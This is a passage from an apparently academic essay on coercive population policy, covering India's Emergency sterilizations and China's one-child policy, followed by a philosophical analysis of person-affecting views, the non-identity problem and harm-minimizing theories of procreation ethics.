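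That is a good reason to fear a sterilization program in a dictatorship, but it doesn't show that every sterilization program ends in killing. The United States and Sweden let officials override people's wishes about having children, but they did not exempt doctors who killed patients from murder laws.

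## India and China: compulsory birth limits to raise income per person

Danish planners wanted fewer births in Greenland to meet their targets for living standards. In the 1970s the governments of India and China used far more force to pursue a similar aim. Indian doctors performed about 8 million sterilizations in a single year, and China officially limited most couples to one child for 35 years. Claims about heredity mattered less in these campaigns than they had in the United States or Germany. Both governments mainly wanted to make a poor country richer, and the usual measure of success was income per person.

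### What a birth does to the figures

Income per person is a country's output divided by its population. A birth adds to the population at once but adds nothing to output until the child is old enough to work, so preventing a birth appears to make the country richer immediately. *The Chinese biopolitical* (Greenhalgh, 2009) describes China's policy as an attempt to raise output per person by slowing the growth of "the denominator". An official Chinese text reprinted in Beijing Review (2011) warned that excessive population growth would hold back income per person and cause serious difficulties with food, housing, schools and jobs.

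Suppose a village has 100 people, 60 of whom work and produce 10 units each a year. Then a girl is born who will live for 60 years and work for 40 of them.

| Situation | Output | People | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the birth | 600 | 100 | 6.00 |
| The girl is too young to work | 600 | 101 | 5.94 |
| She works and adds 10 units a year | 610 | 101 | 6.04 |
| She works and adds 8 units a year | 608 | 101 | 6.02 |

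To leave the village's average income unchanged over her lifetime, she has to add 6 units for each of her 60 years, or 360 in all. If she adds 10 units in each of her 40 working years, she produces 400, and the average over those 60 years is higher than it would have been without her. If land is so scarce that another worker adds only 8 units a year, she produces 320, and the average is lower. An official who has to meet a five-year plan will see only the drop in the year of her birth, which is the same in both cases and so doesn't show whether the village will gain or lose over her lifetime.

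The calculation also leaves out how good the girl's life would be for her. On the total view, a happy life counts in favour of her birth even if it lowers other people's incomes a little. Nor does the calculation count the loss to parents who wanted a child and could not have one. Their income per person even rises, because fewer people share it. (Income per person also has the faults of other averages, and can improve when a poor person dies.)

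### Hardin, Ehrlich and foreign money

In 1968, two American biologists made the best-known arguments for compulsory birth limits. One of them, Garrett Hardin, compared parents to herdsmen who share a pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought parents in a welfare state had the same incentive because other people helped to pay for their children. He expected appeals to conscience to fail and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

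This argument suits a rich welfare state better than rural India, where parents paid most of the cost of raising their children and often relied on them in old age. Hardin also required that a majority agree to the coercion, but India's government had suspended civil liberties when it used force, and China's had never held a competitive national election.

Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He also wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilize every man with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause", and should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments for the job.

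Foreign governments and lenders had more direct influence than either writer. Al Jazeera's *India forcibly sterilised 8m men* reports that the World Bank lent India $66 million for sterilization and that the United States made food aid conditional on India's success at population control. *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* (2021) describes how American philanthropies funded much of the research on population after the Second World War and also promoted population control. Despite the pressure from abroad, India's own government, which had a long-standing family planning programme, decided to use force.

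### India's Emergency campaign

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency. The government censored newspapers and detained nearly 35,000 people without trial, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Over the following year Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government post, made sterilization one of his main causes.

A history excerpted in the blog post *Too embarassed to talk about it* (2009) describes how he made the states compete. He would tell one chief minister what another claimed to have done, such as "60 000 operations in two weeks", and encourage the first to do better. The national government had already given each state a target. Many states raised theirs and passed them down to district officials, who involved local staff from every department, not just health workers.

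Officials who missed their quotas could lose their salaries or their jobs, and they in turn put pressure on the public. Al Jazeera reports that the authorities cut off irrigation water as a punishment. Some men accepted cash or a radio in return for sterilization, while others were rounded up and taken away in trucks, according to NewsX. The Luminary, a magazine at Lancaster University, reports that doctors sterilized 1.7 million people in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade. It also describes letters in which the central government congratulated states that had beaten their targets and urged them to continue.

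After the Emergency, a commission led by the retired judge J. C. Shah collected the sterilization figures. *Data on Sterilization* (2025), from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, reproduces them for every state. The table gives a selection for the peak year, 1976–77.

| Place | Target | Operations | Percentage of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427 |
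| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209 |
| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93 |
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191 |

The commission also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization during the Emergency, about one for every 6,000 operations over the two years. There were 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people.

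By this stage, officials' goals had little to do with income per person. The government wanted fewer births in order to raise incomes, and it measured progress by counting sterilizations. A district officer whose salary depended on that count had no reason to care whether an operation prevented a birth. Sterilizing a sixty-year-old widower counted as much as sterilizing a young father, and the widower was perhaps easier to coerce. Peru's government also gave its health workers sterilization quotas in the 1990s.

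Nobody knows how many of the 8 million operations were forced. In 2025 a member of parliament asked whether government records distinguished between voluntary and coerced sterilizations, and the ministry gave only totals. Al Jazeera's headline is too strong, because about a quarter of the patients were women and some of the men agreed. India had also carried out 2.6 million sterilizations the year before. Even so, the number of willing patients is unlikely to have tripled in a year when officials' jobs depended on finding patients.

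Indira Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Her Congress party won no seats in Delhi, Haryana or Uttar Pradesh, where officials had far exceeded their sterilization targets, but it did well in Kerala. Arrests and slum clearances had also hit the north hardest, so sterilization was not the only reason for the losses there. The new government abandoned the campaign.

India never returned to sterilizing men on that scale. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* cites a 2015–16 national survey in which 36 percent relied on female sterilization and 0.3 percent on male sterilization, although a vasectomy is simpler and safer. India still carried out nearly 4 million sterilizations in 2013–14.

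### Song Jian's model

China's one-child policy owed part of its scientific authority to Song Jian, a missile engineer. In 1975 he visited what is now the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where a young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, showed him around. Waning writes in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* that the two men ran out of conversation and went to the campus bar. Olsder mentioned his group's work on population, and Song was immediately interested.

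That work belonged to control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target by adjusting an input. Engineers use it to guide missiles. Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, applied it to an overpopulated country that wants to shrink as quickly as possible. Let p(t, r) be the density of people aged r at time t, μ(r) the death rate at age r, and u(t) the birth rate. They scaled age so that nobody lives beyond 1. The population then follows

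∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μ(r) p(t, r), with p(t, 0) = u(t)

In the model, people age, some die, and new people arrive only by birth. The planner chooses u(t) to reach a smaller population with a given age profile in the shortest time T.

With no other condition the answer is trivial. The planner cuts births to the new level at once and waits one full lifespan for everyone born earlier to die. But this could leave too few workers to support the old, so Olsder and Strijbos required people of working age, between a and b, to make up at least a share α of the population at every moment:

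∫ₐᵇ p(t, r) dr ≥ α ∫₀¹ p(t, r) dr

Births may then have to come down in stages. Suppose people work for the first half of their lives and are retired for the second, and each worker can support at most two retired people. If 100 people used to be born in each half-lifetime, births can fall to 50 in the next and 25 in the one after, but no faster. A strict one-child rule also halves each generation, so in this example it would shrink the population as fast as possible while leaving enough workers to support the retired.

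In this model, the planner sets the birth rate. The model leaves out parents' wishes and the force a government might need to impose the chosen rate. Olsder and Strijbos wrote that they were not concerned with these social and political problems. It is reasonable to set them aside in a mathematical paper, but not when making policy.

Song had access to fast computers that Chinese demographers lacked, and his group used them to project China's population a century ahead for different numbers of children per woman. The group also decided what size the population ought to be. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) gives this optimum as 700 million or less by about 2080, and other accounts put it at 650 to 700 million. China already had nearly a billion people, and the group claimed that it could reach the optimum only if women had, on average, closer to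 one child than two.

The group's calculations set a target population and treated births per woman as the means of reaching it. The group did not estimate how well people would live at 700 million or at a billion, or compare the benefits of a smaller population with the harm of forcing parents to comply. The idea that China's population had to shrink came partly from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, an international organization that expected growth to exhaust the world's resources. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy*, Greenhalgh (2003) argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, and she therefore rejects the popular American view that it was simply the product of a repressive communist regime.

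According to China Daily, Song found that China's population had grown by an average of 2.5 percent a year over the ten years to 1977, and he concluded that without a check it would reach four billion by 2050. But growth had already fallen steeply within that period, from 2.5 percent in 1970 to 1.57 percent in 1975.

### From the model to the one-child policy

Greenhalgh disagrees somewhat with Whyte's group about how much Song mattered. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that he redefined China's population problem, devised the solution of one child for nearly everyone, and persuaded the leadership that it was the only way out. Marketplace (2010), summarizing her book *Just One Child*, says he "wowed" officials with computer projections at important meetings. They also trusted him because he had worked on the country's defence.

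Whyte and colleagues point out that leaders had begun to consider a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's projections reached them. Deng Xiaoping and others wanted faster growth in income per person by almost any means. They had put the vice-premier Chen Muhua in charge of birth control, and she pushed for the limit. Olsder, too, thinks the policy would have come without him, perhaps in a different form or at another time. The records of the decision are still incomplete, but Song's work probably does more to explain why a one-child limit came to look unavoidable than why leaders first considered it.

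Later research found that China could have come close to replacement fertility, the level of about 2.1 births per woman at which a population eventually stops growing, by allowing two children and requiring a gap between them. The leadership instead adopted what it called "the only solution", regardless of the social costs. In September 1980 the Party published an open letter asking its members to take the lead in having one child so that the population would stay below 1.2 billion in 2000 (quoted in The China Project, *One of the most troubling social policies of modern times*, 2023).

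### Enforcement

Coercion in China began well before 1980. From the early 1970s, a campaign called "later, longer, fewer" made people marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local birth-planning workers kept records of each woman's contraception and sometimes her menstrual cycle. Some factories had birth quotas, and a woman without an allotment was not supposed to become pregnant even if she had no children. A baby born without an allotment could be denied the household registration needed for rations and schooling.

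In 1983, under the one-child policy, Chinese doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilizations, more than twice India's total in its peak year. They also performed 14.4 million abortions and inserted 17.8 million contraceptive coils. Rural families resisted, and from 1984 most rural areas allowed a second child if the first was a girl. Ethnic minorities had looser limits. If everyone had obeyed the local rules of the late 1990s, about two thirds of the population would still have had only one child.

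Around 1990 the Chinese government made local Party secretaries and other powerful officials responsible for meeting birth targets. Under a "one-veto rule", an official who missed the target could lose a promotion or even his post, however well the local economy had done. Indian officials had faced a similar threat in 1976, but China's lasted for decades. In 2012 officials forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion at seven months, and photographs of her lying beside her stillborn daughter caused outrage online.

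The Chinese government began to relax its limit in 2013, when it allowed couples to have two children if either partner was an only child. It extended this to all couples in 2015 and raised the limit to three in 2021. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, couples can now in practice have as many children as they like, and the system for punishing unplanned births no longer exists.

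### Sen's comparison with Kerala and Tamil Nadu

The Indian economist Amartya Sen has argued for decades that compulsion was unnecessary. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he compared the number of births per woman in China with the number in two southern Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, where women were relatively well educated and health care was better than in most of India.

| Place | 1979 | 1991 |
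|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Fertility fell more in both states than in China, without a one-child rule. Sen thinks that women with schooling and jobs have more say in family decisions and choose to have fewer children. Truthdig's *Women's Progress — Not the One-Child Policy — Is What Cut Births in China* reports that, after China dropped the policy, he credited the same causes for much of China's decline.

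The Emergency figures give his argument some support. In 1976–77 Kerala missed its sterilization target, while Madhya Pradesh performed nearly four times as many sterilizations as its target required. Yet Ramasundaram's *Causes for the Rapid Fertility Decline in Tamil Nadu* reports that in the mid-1990s Kerala and Tamil Nadu were the only large Indian states that had reached replacement fertility. A year of mass sterilization did little to lower fertility in Madhya Pradesh, where women still had good reasons to want large families.

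Sen's table starts in 1979 and so leaves out China's largest fall in fertility, from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. Whyte and colleagues, who are severe critics of the one-child policy, think coercion was the main cause of that fall. Tamil Nadu was not free of pressure either, since it beat its Emergency sterilization target by 14 percent. The comparison is good evidence that China did not need the one-child policy after 1980, but weaker evidence that persuasion would have worked as quickly in the poorer China of 1970.

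For that earlier period, China's neighbours make a better comparison. Whyte and colleagues note that these countries also reached very low fertility, through economic growth and voluntary family planning. Even if this took a few years longer in some places, the delay would not justify confining pregnant women until they agreed to abortions, as officials did in one Guangdong village in 1979 and 1980.

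### The 400 million births

China's government has long claimed that its policy prevented 400 million births. The figure is based on an official study from the late 1990s. The researchers fitted a straight line to China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, which had fallen slowly from 37.0 to 33.4 per thousand people, and assumed that without birth control the rate would have followed that line until 1998. By comparing this projection with actual births, they estimated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with births prevented in the 1970s.

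Whyte and colleagues tested the straight-line projection against 16 countries, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no compulsory limits.

| Births per thousand people | 1970 | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection for China without birth control | — | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| Average of the 16 countries | 35.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 |

Birth rates in those countries fell much faster than the line, and China's would probably have fallen faster still because its economy grew faster than theirs. Whyte and colleagues call the 400 million claim "entirely bogus".

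The demographer Daniel Goodkind disagreed in 2017. He used the same 16 countries, added Vietnam and India, and concluded that the one-child program had indeed made China's population about 400 million smaller by 2015. Science reported his view that Chinese women would otherwise have had two children on average since 1990. He accused other scholars of uniting to play down the policy's effect. Adding India raised the predicted number of Chinese births, because India's birth rate fell more slowly than the average of the original 16 countries.

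Other estimates are lower. Therese Hesketh, a specialist in global health, told Gizmodo that the true figure was between 100 million and 400 million. A letter to The New York Review of Books put it at "certainly many fewer than 200 million". Each estimate depends on a guess about how many children people would have had if China's laws had been different. The higher ones are hard to reconcile with the years after 1980, when coercion increased sharply but fertility fluctuated for most of the decade.

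Supporters of China's one-child policy present every prevented birth as a gain, and the officials who cited 400 million prevented births counted them as savings. In 2014 *The Economist* ranked the policy fourth among the actions that had done most to slow climate change, and some philosophers have defended a one-child limit on similar grounds. On the total view, though, preventing 400 million births would be an enormous loss if those people would have had good lives, unless their presence would have made everyone else much worse off.

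### Fewer births and higher incomes

Kerala's experience also casts doubt on the economic argument. Manushi's *Why Kerala Remains Exceptional* (2022) reviews a book by the demographers Mari Bhat and Irudaya Rajan, who found that fertility fell sharply there without much change in the structure of the economy, and that the fall did not then have the desired economic effect. A smaller population raises income per person only if output does not fall in proportion, and output depends on many other things.

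China's incomes rose enormously after 1980. Fewer children meant fewer dependants for each worker, which probably helped for a time, but the country was also opening its markets and moving workers from farms into factories. Whyte and colleagues list harms that came later, including a rapidly ageing population, rising labour costs and a badly distorted ratio of boys to girls. The ratio was distorted because many couples allowed only one child aborted or abandoned girls. An old preference for sons was part of the cause, but the limit made it far more damaging.

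The child in the village example lowers income per person in her first years and raises it later, when she works. China has reached that later period, and it has fewer workers because of the children who were never born. Its government now wants more births. The research organization RAND reviewed the government's efforts to raise fertility from 2015 to 2025 and found that they had not reversed the decline.

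## Counting only harm to particular people: Ross's case

China's planners treated every prevented birth as a gain, while Romania's did the same for every additional birth. On a person-affecting view, the number of births prevented or added doesn't matter much by itself, because an act can be wrong on welfare grounds only if it is worse for some particular person. On this view, a government cannot do good simply by changing who exists, because a girl who never exists has lost nothing, and her absence benefits nobody unless someone else's life goes better without her.

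### Making people happy

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) defended utilitarianism against the charge that it obliges people to have as many children as possible, provided the children would be happy on balance. He argued that a utilitarian duty exists only if we can say whose happiness is at stake. If a couple decide not to have a happy child, there is no child whose happiness they have failed to increase. If they do have her, she is happy, but she isn't happier than she was before, because she didn't exist.

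Narveson imagined a country called Fervia, whose king announces a great increase in the Fervians' happiness because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. If ten Fervians at a welfare level of 5 gain ten fellow citizens at 9, average welfare rises from 5 to 7, yet none of the original ten is any happier. The average rises only because the king has changed the group he is averaging over. Sterilizing people whose children would fall below the average also raises it by changing who is counted. Many years later, Narveson said his main point was that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy, but not to making happy people.

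He thought a couple have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, but no duty to have one who would be happy. He reasoned that they can break the rule against letting people suffer when they could prevent it, or the rule that everyone should be as happy as possible, only if they fail a real person. If they don't have a happy child, no such person exists, but if they have a miserable child, they have failed that child.

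Philosophers call this pair of claims the procreation asymmetry: it is wrong to create a miserable person, but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, illustrates it with buttons that create people without making anyone else worse off. Eve would have 60 years of happiness, and Zeke would have 60 years of suffering. Zeke could complain if you pressed his button, but if you don't press Eve's, she will never exist to complain.

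The claim about Zeke is harder to fit with a person-affecting view than it looks. If being born makes Eve no better off, it should make Zeke no worse off, so creating him is worse for nobody. Narveson admitted that his result looked peculiar. Defenders usually respond by recognizing two kinds of harm, which Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, calls comparative and existential. An option does comparative harm to a person if she would also exist, and be better off, under some alternative. It does existential harm if her lifetime welfare is below zero and she would not exist under some alternative. Existential harm may be somewhat stipulative, but few people would want a theory that permitted creating Zeke.

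### What the view blocks

Suppose five people will each have a lifetime welfare of 10 if a ruler leaves them alone, and 4 if he kills them now. He can also create five new people with a welfare of 50 each. Killing and replacing the five raises total welfare from 50 to 270, so the total view favours it. On a person-affecting view, each of the five loses 6, and the replacements' happiness cannot make up for this, because they would have had no complaint if the ruler had never created them.

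The person-affecting view also removes the total view's argument for forcing women to have children, which is that a child's happiness can outweigh what her mother loses. On the person-affecting view, the child would lose nothing by never existing, so the mother's loss is the only harm.

Eugenicists often said they were acting for the child, but being born does not harm a child whose life would be worth living, so sterilizing her mother spares her no harm. Inherited deafness or a poor home would be a reason, for the child's sake, to prevent her birth only if it made her life as a whole worse than no life at all. Neither Virginia's sterilization law nor Germany's required anyone to show that it would.

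Anyone inclined to think badly of other people's lives can exploit this exception. Narveson's two examples of predictable misery were a child with a painful, lifelong hereditary disease and a child whose parents are "poverty-stricken unemployables living in a slum". He may be right about the worst diseases, but sterilization boards made the same judgment about poor families, and plenty of people who grew up in slums are glad to be alive. Moreover, the duty he describes falls on the parents, and it does not follow that anyone else may enforce it, as Benatar insists about his own view.

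### The non-identity problem

Parfit describes a strict form of the view, on which one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one. He also found the best-known problem with it. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now, and the child has a hard life that is still worth living. If she waited until she was 21, she could give a child a much better start, but it would be a different child, so waiting would not benefit the first one. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham gives the early child a welfare of 5 and the later one 10. Neither child could have been better off, so on a person-affecting view there is nothing wrong with having the child now, though most people think the girl should wait.

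This is the non-identity problem. Pummer applies it to climate policy. Cutting carbon emissions would leave each of the 8 billion people now alive slightly worse off, but would make life much better for the trillions who live two centuries from now or later. It would also change when and how people conceive their children, and the effects would spread until the population was made up of entirely different people than if emissions had not been cut. As long as the people born without the cuts have lives worth living, not cutting emissions is worse for none of them.

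This view offers some reassurance to someone worried about coercion, because the girl's child has no complaint and so no official can override the girl's decision for the child's sake. But the same reasoning excuses a government that leaves later generations a ruined country.

Campbell notes that many philosophers now accept the result in cases like the girl's. Others, including Johann Frick and Michael Otsuka, hold that it can be wrong to create someone with a good life when one could have created someone else with a better life. Pummer proposes that the suffering in a life is always a reason against creating it, even if the life is good overall, while the happiness in it can at most help make creating it permissible. If two possible children would both have good lives, we may have to choose the one who would suffer less. On this view, the dirtier climate policy is wrong if people born under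 it would suffer more, but the view seems less able to explain what is wrong with the policy if they would only be less happy.

### Choosing embryos

A choice between embryos raises the same problem, because each embryo would become a different person. Gardner (2014) imagines a woman, Barbara, who uses IVF to select an embryo with a gene for poor health because she wants sympathy from her friends and family. Her son Billy has a life worth living, and he would not have existed if she had chosen differently. Her act seems objectionable, but it is hard to say how she harmed Billy.

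In 2001 the Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle under which Barbara acted wrongly. He called it procreative beneficence, and it requires parents who can choose to have the child likely to have the best life, judging by the available evidence. Parents can violate it without harming anyone, because it compares the lives of different possible children. If three embryos have expected welfare levels of 8, 7 and 6, parents may pick any of them on a simple person-affecting view, while Savulescu thinks they should pick the first. He would let doctors advise and persuade parents, but not force them.

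Robert Sparrow, another Australian philosopher, objects that this leads back towards the old eugenics. How well a child's life goes depends partly on how other people treat her, so parents in a racist society would have a reason to select lighter skin. Women live longer than men on average, which would give many parents a reason to select girls. If welfare gives parents such strong reasons to choose one kind of child, someone who judges policies by their results will find it hard to explain why the state should leave the choice to them. Savulescu can answer that parents' freedom matters too, but his case against state control would then rest on that freedom alone.

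Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases and abnormal numbers of chromosomes. Several American companies now sell scores, based on many genes, that estimate an embryo's risk of common diseases, and some predict height or intelligence. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by such scores. The predictions are uncertain, and embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do, so choosing the one with the best score usually brings only a small expected gain. A few extra points of intelligence also may not make a person's life better.

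### Minimizing harm

Some options harm one person and some harm another, so a person-affecting view needs a way to weigh harms. Meacham's Harm Minimizing View compares each person's welfare with the best she could have had. Her peak is her highest welfare in any outcome the agent could bring about, counting outcomes in which she doesn't exist as 0. The harm of an option is

Harm = (p₁ − w₁) + (p₂ − w₂) + … + (pₙ − wₙ)

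where w is a person's welfare under that option, p is her peak, and the sum covers only the n people who exist if the agent chooses it. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm.

This implies the procreation asymmetry. Creating a person with welfare 5, whose only alternative is never existing, adds no harm because she is at her peak. If a new person has welfare −5, her peak is 0, so creating her adds 5 units of harm. If the agent must create both people or neither, the view requires creating neither.

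The view has stranger results when there are more options. Suppose the same three people could exist in either of two ways, or not at all.

| Option | First person | Second person | Third person | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal future | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal future | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Empty future | — | — | — | 0 |

In the unequal future, the first person is 1 unit below her peak of 2. In the equal future, the third is 1 unit below her peak of 3. Everyone in both futures has a life worth living, but an agent who minimizes harm must choose the empty future, because it contains nobody who could have been better off. The empty future would still involve the least harm even if everyone's life were much better, with levels of 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 in one future and 1,002 for everyone in the other. In practice, there is nearly always some way to make one future person better off by making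 another worse off, so an official who minimized harm would often have a reason to prevent births altogether.

Meacham discusses a similar case, in which two people could have welfare levels of 5 and 10, or 6 and 9, or not exist, and he accepts the result. He thinks it looks wrong only because we assume that an option permissible in a choice between two must stay permissible when a third is added. That assumption does sometimes fail. Having a child at 5 is fine if the only alternative is having no child, but not if the parents could give the same child 10 without sacrificing anything. But here the added option is better for the child, whereas in the three-person case the empty future does the least harm only because the people are missing from it.

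Another objection is that any long human future will contain some lives with negative welfare, so minimizing harm would mean letting humanity die out. Meacham replies that there is no reason to think a decision to have children leads to more harm overall than a decision not to. He also suggests measuring harm by a person's expected welfare. A child who will probably have a good life then wouldn't count against having children, even though a few such children will be miserable. This would protect most births, but not those to parents whose children an official expected to be miserable.

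Meacham's solution to the non-identity problem causes more trouble. For moral purposes, he treats the 14-year-old's two possible children as the same child. To compare two outcomes, he first matches the people who already exist with themselves, then pairs as many of the others as possible, one to one, in whichever way makes the harm smallest. This pairs the girl's early child, who would have a welfare of 5, with the later one, who would have a welfare of 10, so having a child now does 5 units of harm.

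The rule doesn't require the paired children to have anything in common, so it can also pair children of different mothers. Suppose a state will let only one of two women have a child. The first woman's child would have a welfare of 5, the second woman's would have 10, and each woman would lose equally by going childless. Choosing the first woman does 5 more units of harm, so the state must choose the second. Edgeworth's plan centres on the same swap, but here the state can claim to be protecting a child.

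The replacement argument also applies under this rule. Suppose that if the ruler spares the five people at 10 whom he could kill and replace, they will have five children, also at 10. The rule pairs these children with the five replacements at 50. Sparing everyone then does 40 units of harm to each child, or 200 in total, while the killing does only 30.

Even without the pairing rule, minimizing harm can favour killing. If the five would have many happy descendants and 40 whose well-being is −1, sparing them does 40 units of harm and killing them does 30. Meacham says his theory is about well-being and allows that one might build in considerations such as rights, which these examples suggest it needs.

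### Anne and Bob

A well-known case against minimizing harm comes from Ross's *Rethinking the person-affecting principle* (2015). In Campbell's version, Anne exists under every option, but Bob exists under only two.

| Option | Anne | Bob | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | — | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

Anne's peak is 10 and Bob's is 1,000. Option 2 gives Anne her peak but leaves Bob 990 units below his. Option 1 leaves Anne 9 units below her peak and does no harm to Bob, because he doesn't exist in that option. An agent who minimizes harm must therefore choose option 1, even though option 2 would give both Anne and Bob 10.

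This is hard to accept, since option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. The only objection to it is that Bob could have had an even better life if the agent had ruined Anne's. If the agent refuses to ruin Anne's life, the only other way to spare Bob this harm is to prevent him from existing, which he would have little reason to want. The philosopher Joe Horton calls this a "backfiring objection".

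If option 3 were not available, option 2 would do no harm and the agent would have to choose it. So the possibility of an atrocity that nobody is going to commit makes it wrong to create Bob. An official looking for a reason to prevent a birth could often find such a possibility, because one could often do something terrible to existing people for a child's benefit.

### Reasonable objections

In *Harms and objections*, McDermott (2019) tries to keep the asymmetry without making it wrong to create happy people whenever some of them could have been happier at others' expense. On his theory, an option is permissible if nobody can reasonably object to it. A person can reasonably object only if some alternative would be better for her and do less total harm.

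Option 2 is permissible because neither Bob nor Anne can reasonably object to it. Bob would prefer option 3, but option 3 does 2,010 units of harm and option 2 does 990. Anne has no objection because option 2 gives her the best life she could have. Unfortunately, option 1 is also permissible, because although Anne would prefer option 2, it does more total harm than option 1, so she cannot reasonably object to staying at option 1.

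Horton's theory, published in 2021, gives the better answer that option 2 is the only permissible one. Thornley, in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, sets out his rule and a clarification that Horton gave later. Roughly, a person who exists under option X and has not consented to it can reasonably object to X if there is an alternative Y that meets four conditions:

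1. Y is better for her than X.
2. The people who exist under X would have more welfare in total under Y, counting anyone who would not exist as 0.
3. Total welfare is higher among the people who exist under Y than among the people who exist under X.
4. Nobody can reasonably object to Y.

Bob cannot object to option 2 by pointing to option 3, because option 3 would lower total welfare from 20 to −1,000. Anne can object to option 1 by pointing to option 2, which raises her welfare from 1 to 10 and the total from 1 to 20. She can object to option 3 on similar grounds.

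Thornley shows that Horton's theory still has trouble with a related case. Suppose the agent can create Amy alone at welfare level 1, Amy and Bobby at 49 each, or Bobby alone at 100. Bobby can object to having 49, because the third option would give him 100 and raise the total from 98 to 100. Amy cannot object to having 1, because the only option better for her is the one Bobby can object to. The theory therefore permits creating Amy alone at 1 but forbids creating both of them at 49.

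Another theory, by Abelard Podgorski, compares options two at a time and lets the happiness of new people offset other people's complaints. An option is wrong only if some other option beats both it and every option it beats. Thornley compares Amy alone at 100 with Amy at 0 alongside Bobby at 2. Amy alone wins, because Bobby's happiness offsets only 2 of the 100 units she would lose. But suppose the agent could also create Bobby alone at 1. Amy at 0 with Bobby at 2 beats this third option, because it is better for Bobby, while Amy alone at 100 only ties with it. Under this theory, ruining Amy's life is then permissible, just because the agent could have created Bobby with a slightly worse life.

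### An impossibility theorem about harm

Campbell finds a further problem for McDermott and Horton and generalizes it into a theorem about every theory of this kind. Ella exists under all three options, and n other people exist only under the last two.

| Option | Ella | Each of the n others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | — |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

If n is 1, both theories permit option 1, in which the only person has a miserable life, even though everyone in option 2 would have a life worth living. On McDermott's theory, Ella can't object to option 1, because option 2 harms the other person by 999 units, while option 1 harms Ella by only 10. On Horton's theory, the other person can object to option 2 by pointing to option 3, so Ella can't use option 2 to object to option 1.

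The theorem shows that the following five conditions cannot all hold:

- **Harmless Permission.** An option is permissible if it does no comparative or existential harm.
- **Less-Improvable Life Acceptance.** Suppose option A harms at most one person, and option B would be even worse for her. If B is not obligatory when A and B are the only options, adding a further option does not make it obligatory.
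- **Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition.** An option under which everyone's life is below zero is wrong if another option would give all those people good lives and add new people, with everyone at the same level.
- **Limit Permissible Harm.** An option is wrong if it harms far more people than the alternatives do, and harms each of them far more.
- **No Dilemmas.** At least one option is always permissible.

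Harmless Permission is the core of a person-affecting theory. Campbell applies it only when the agent is not choosing between different possible children, so the theorem also covers theories with a separate rule for non-identity cases.

The word "far" in Limit Permissible Harm stands for two numerical limits. As Campbell words the condition, these limits could vary from one set of options to another. The proof would then fail, because one could always set the limits high enough to permit anything. The proof works if the limits are the same for every set of options. Suppose they are 100 extra people and 500 extra units of harm each, and let n be 1,000.

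1. If options 1 and 3 are the only ones, option 1 does no harm, because Ella exists either way and is better off at −9 than at −10. By Harmless Permission it is permissible, so option 3 is not obligatory.
2. Now add option 2. Option 1 harms only Ella, and option 3 is still worse for her. By Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, option 3 is still not obligatory.
3. By No Dilemmas, at least one option is permissible. If option 3 were the only one, it would be obligatory, so option 1 or option 2 must be permissible.
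4. Option 1 is wrong by Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition, because option 2 gives Ella and everyone else a life at 1.
5. Option 2 is wrong by Limit Permissible Harm. It leaves 1,000 people 999 units below their peak, while the alternatives harm only Ella, by 10 or 11 units.

The last two steps contradict the third, so a defender of Harmless Permission has to give up one of the other conditions. Campbell thinks the least promising reply is to call Ella's case a dilemma in which every option is wrong, since he sees no independent reason to believe that. He thinks permitting option 1 is nearly as unpromising. Critical-level views also violate the condition that rules out option 1, but only because they can rank adding miserable lives above adding good ones.

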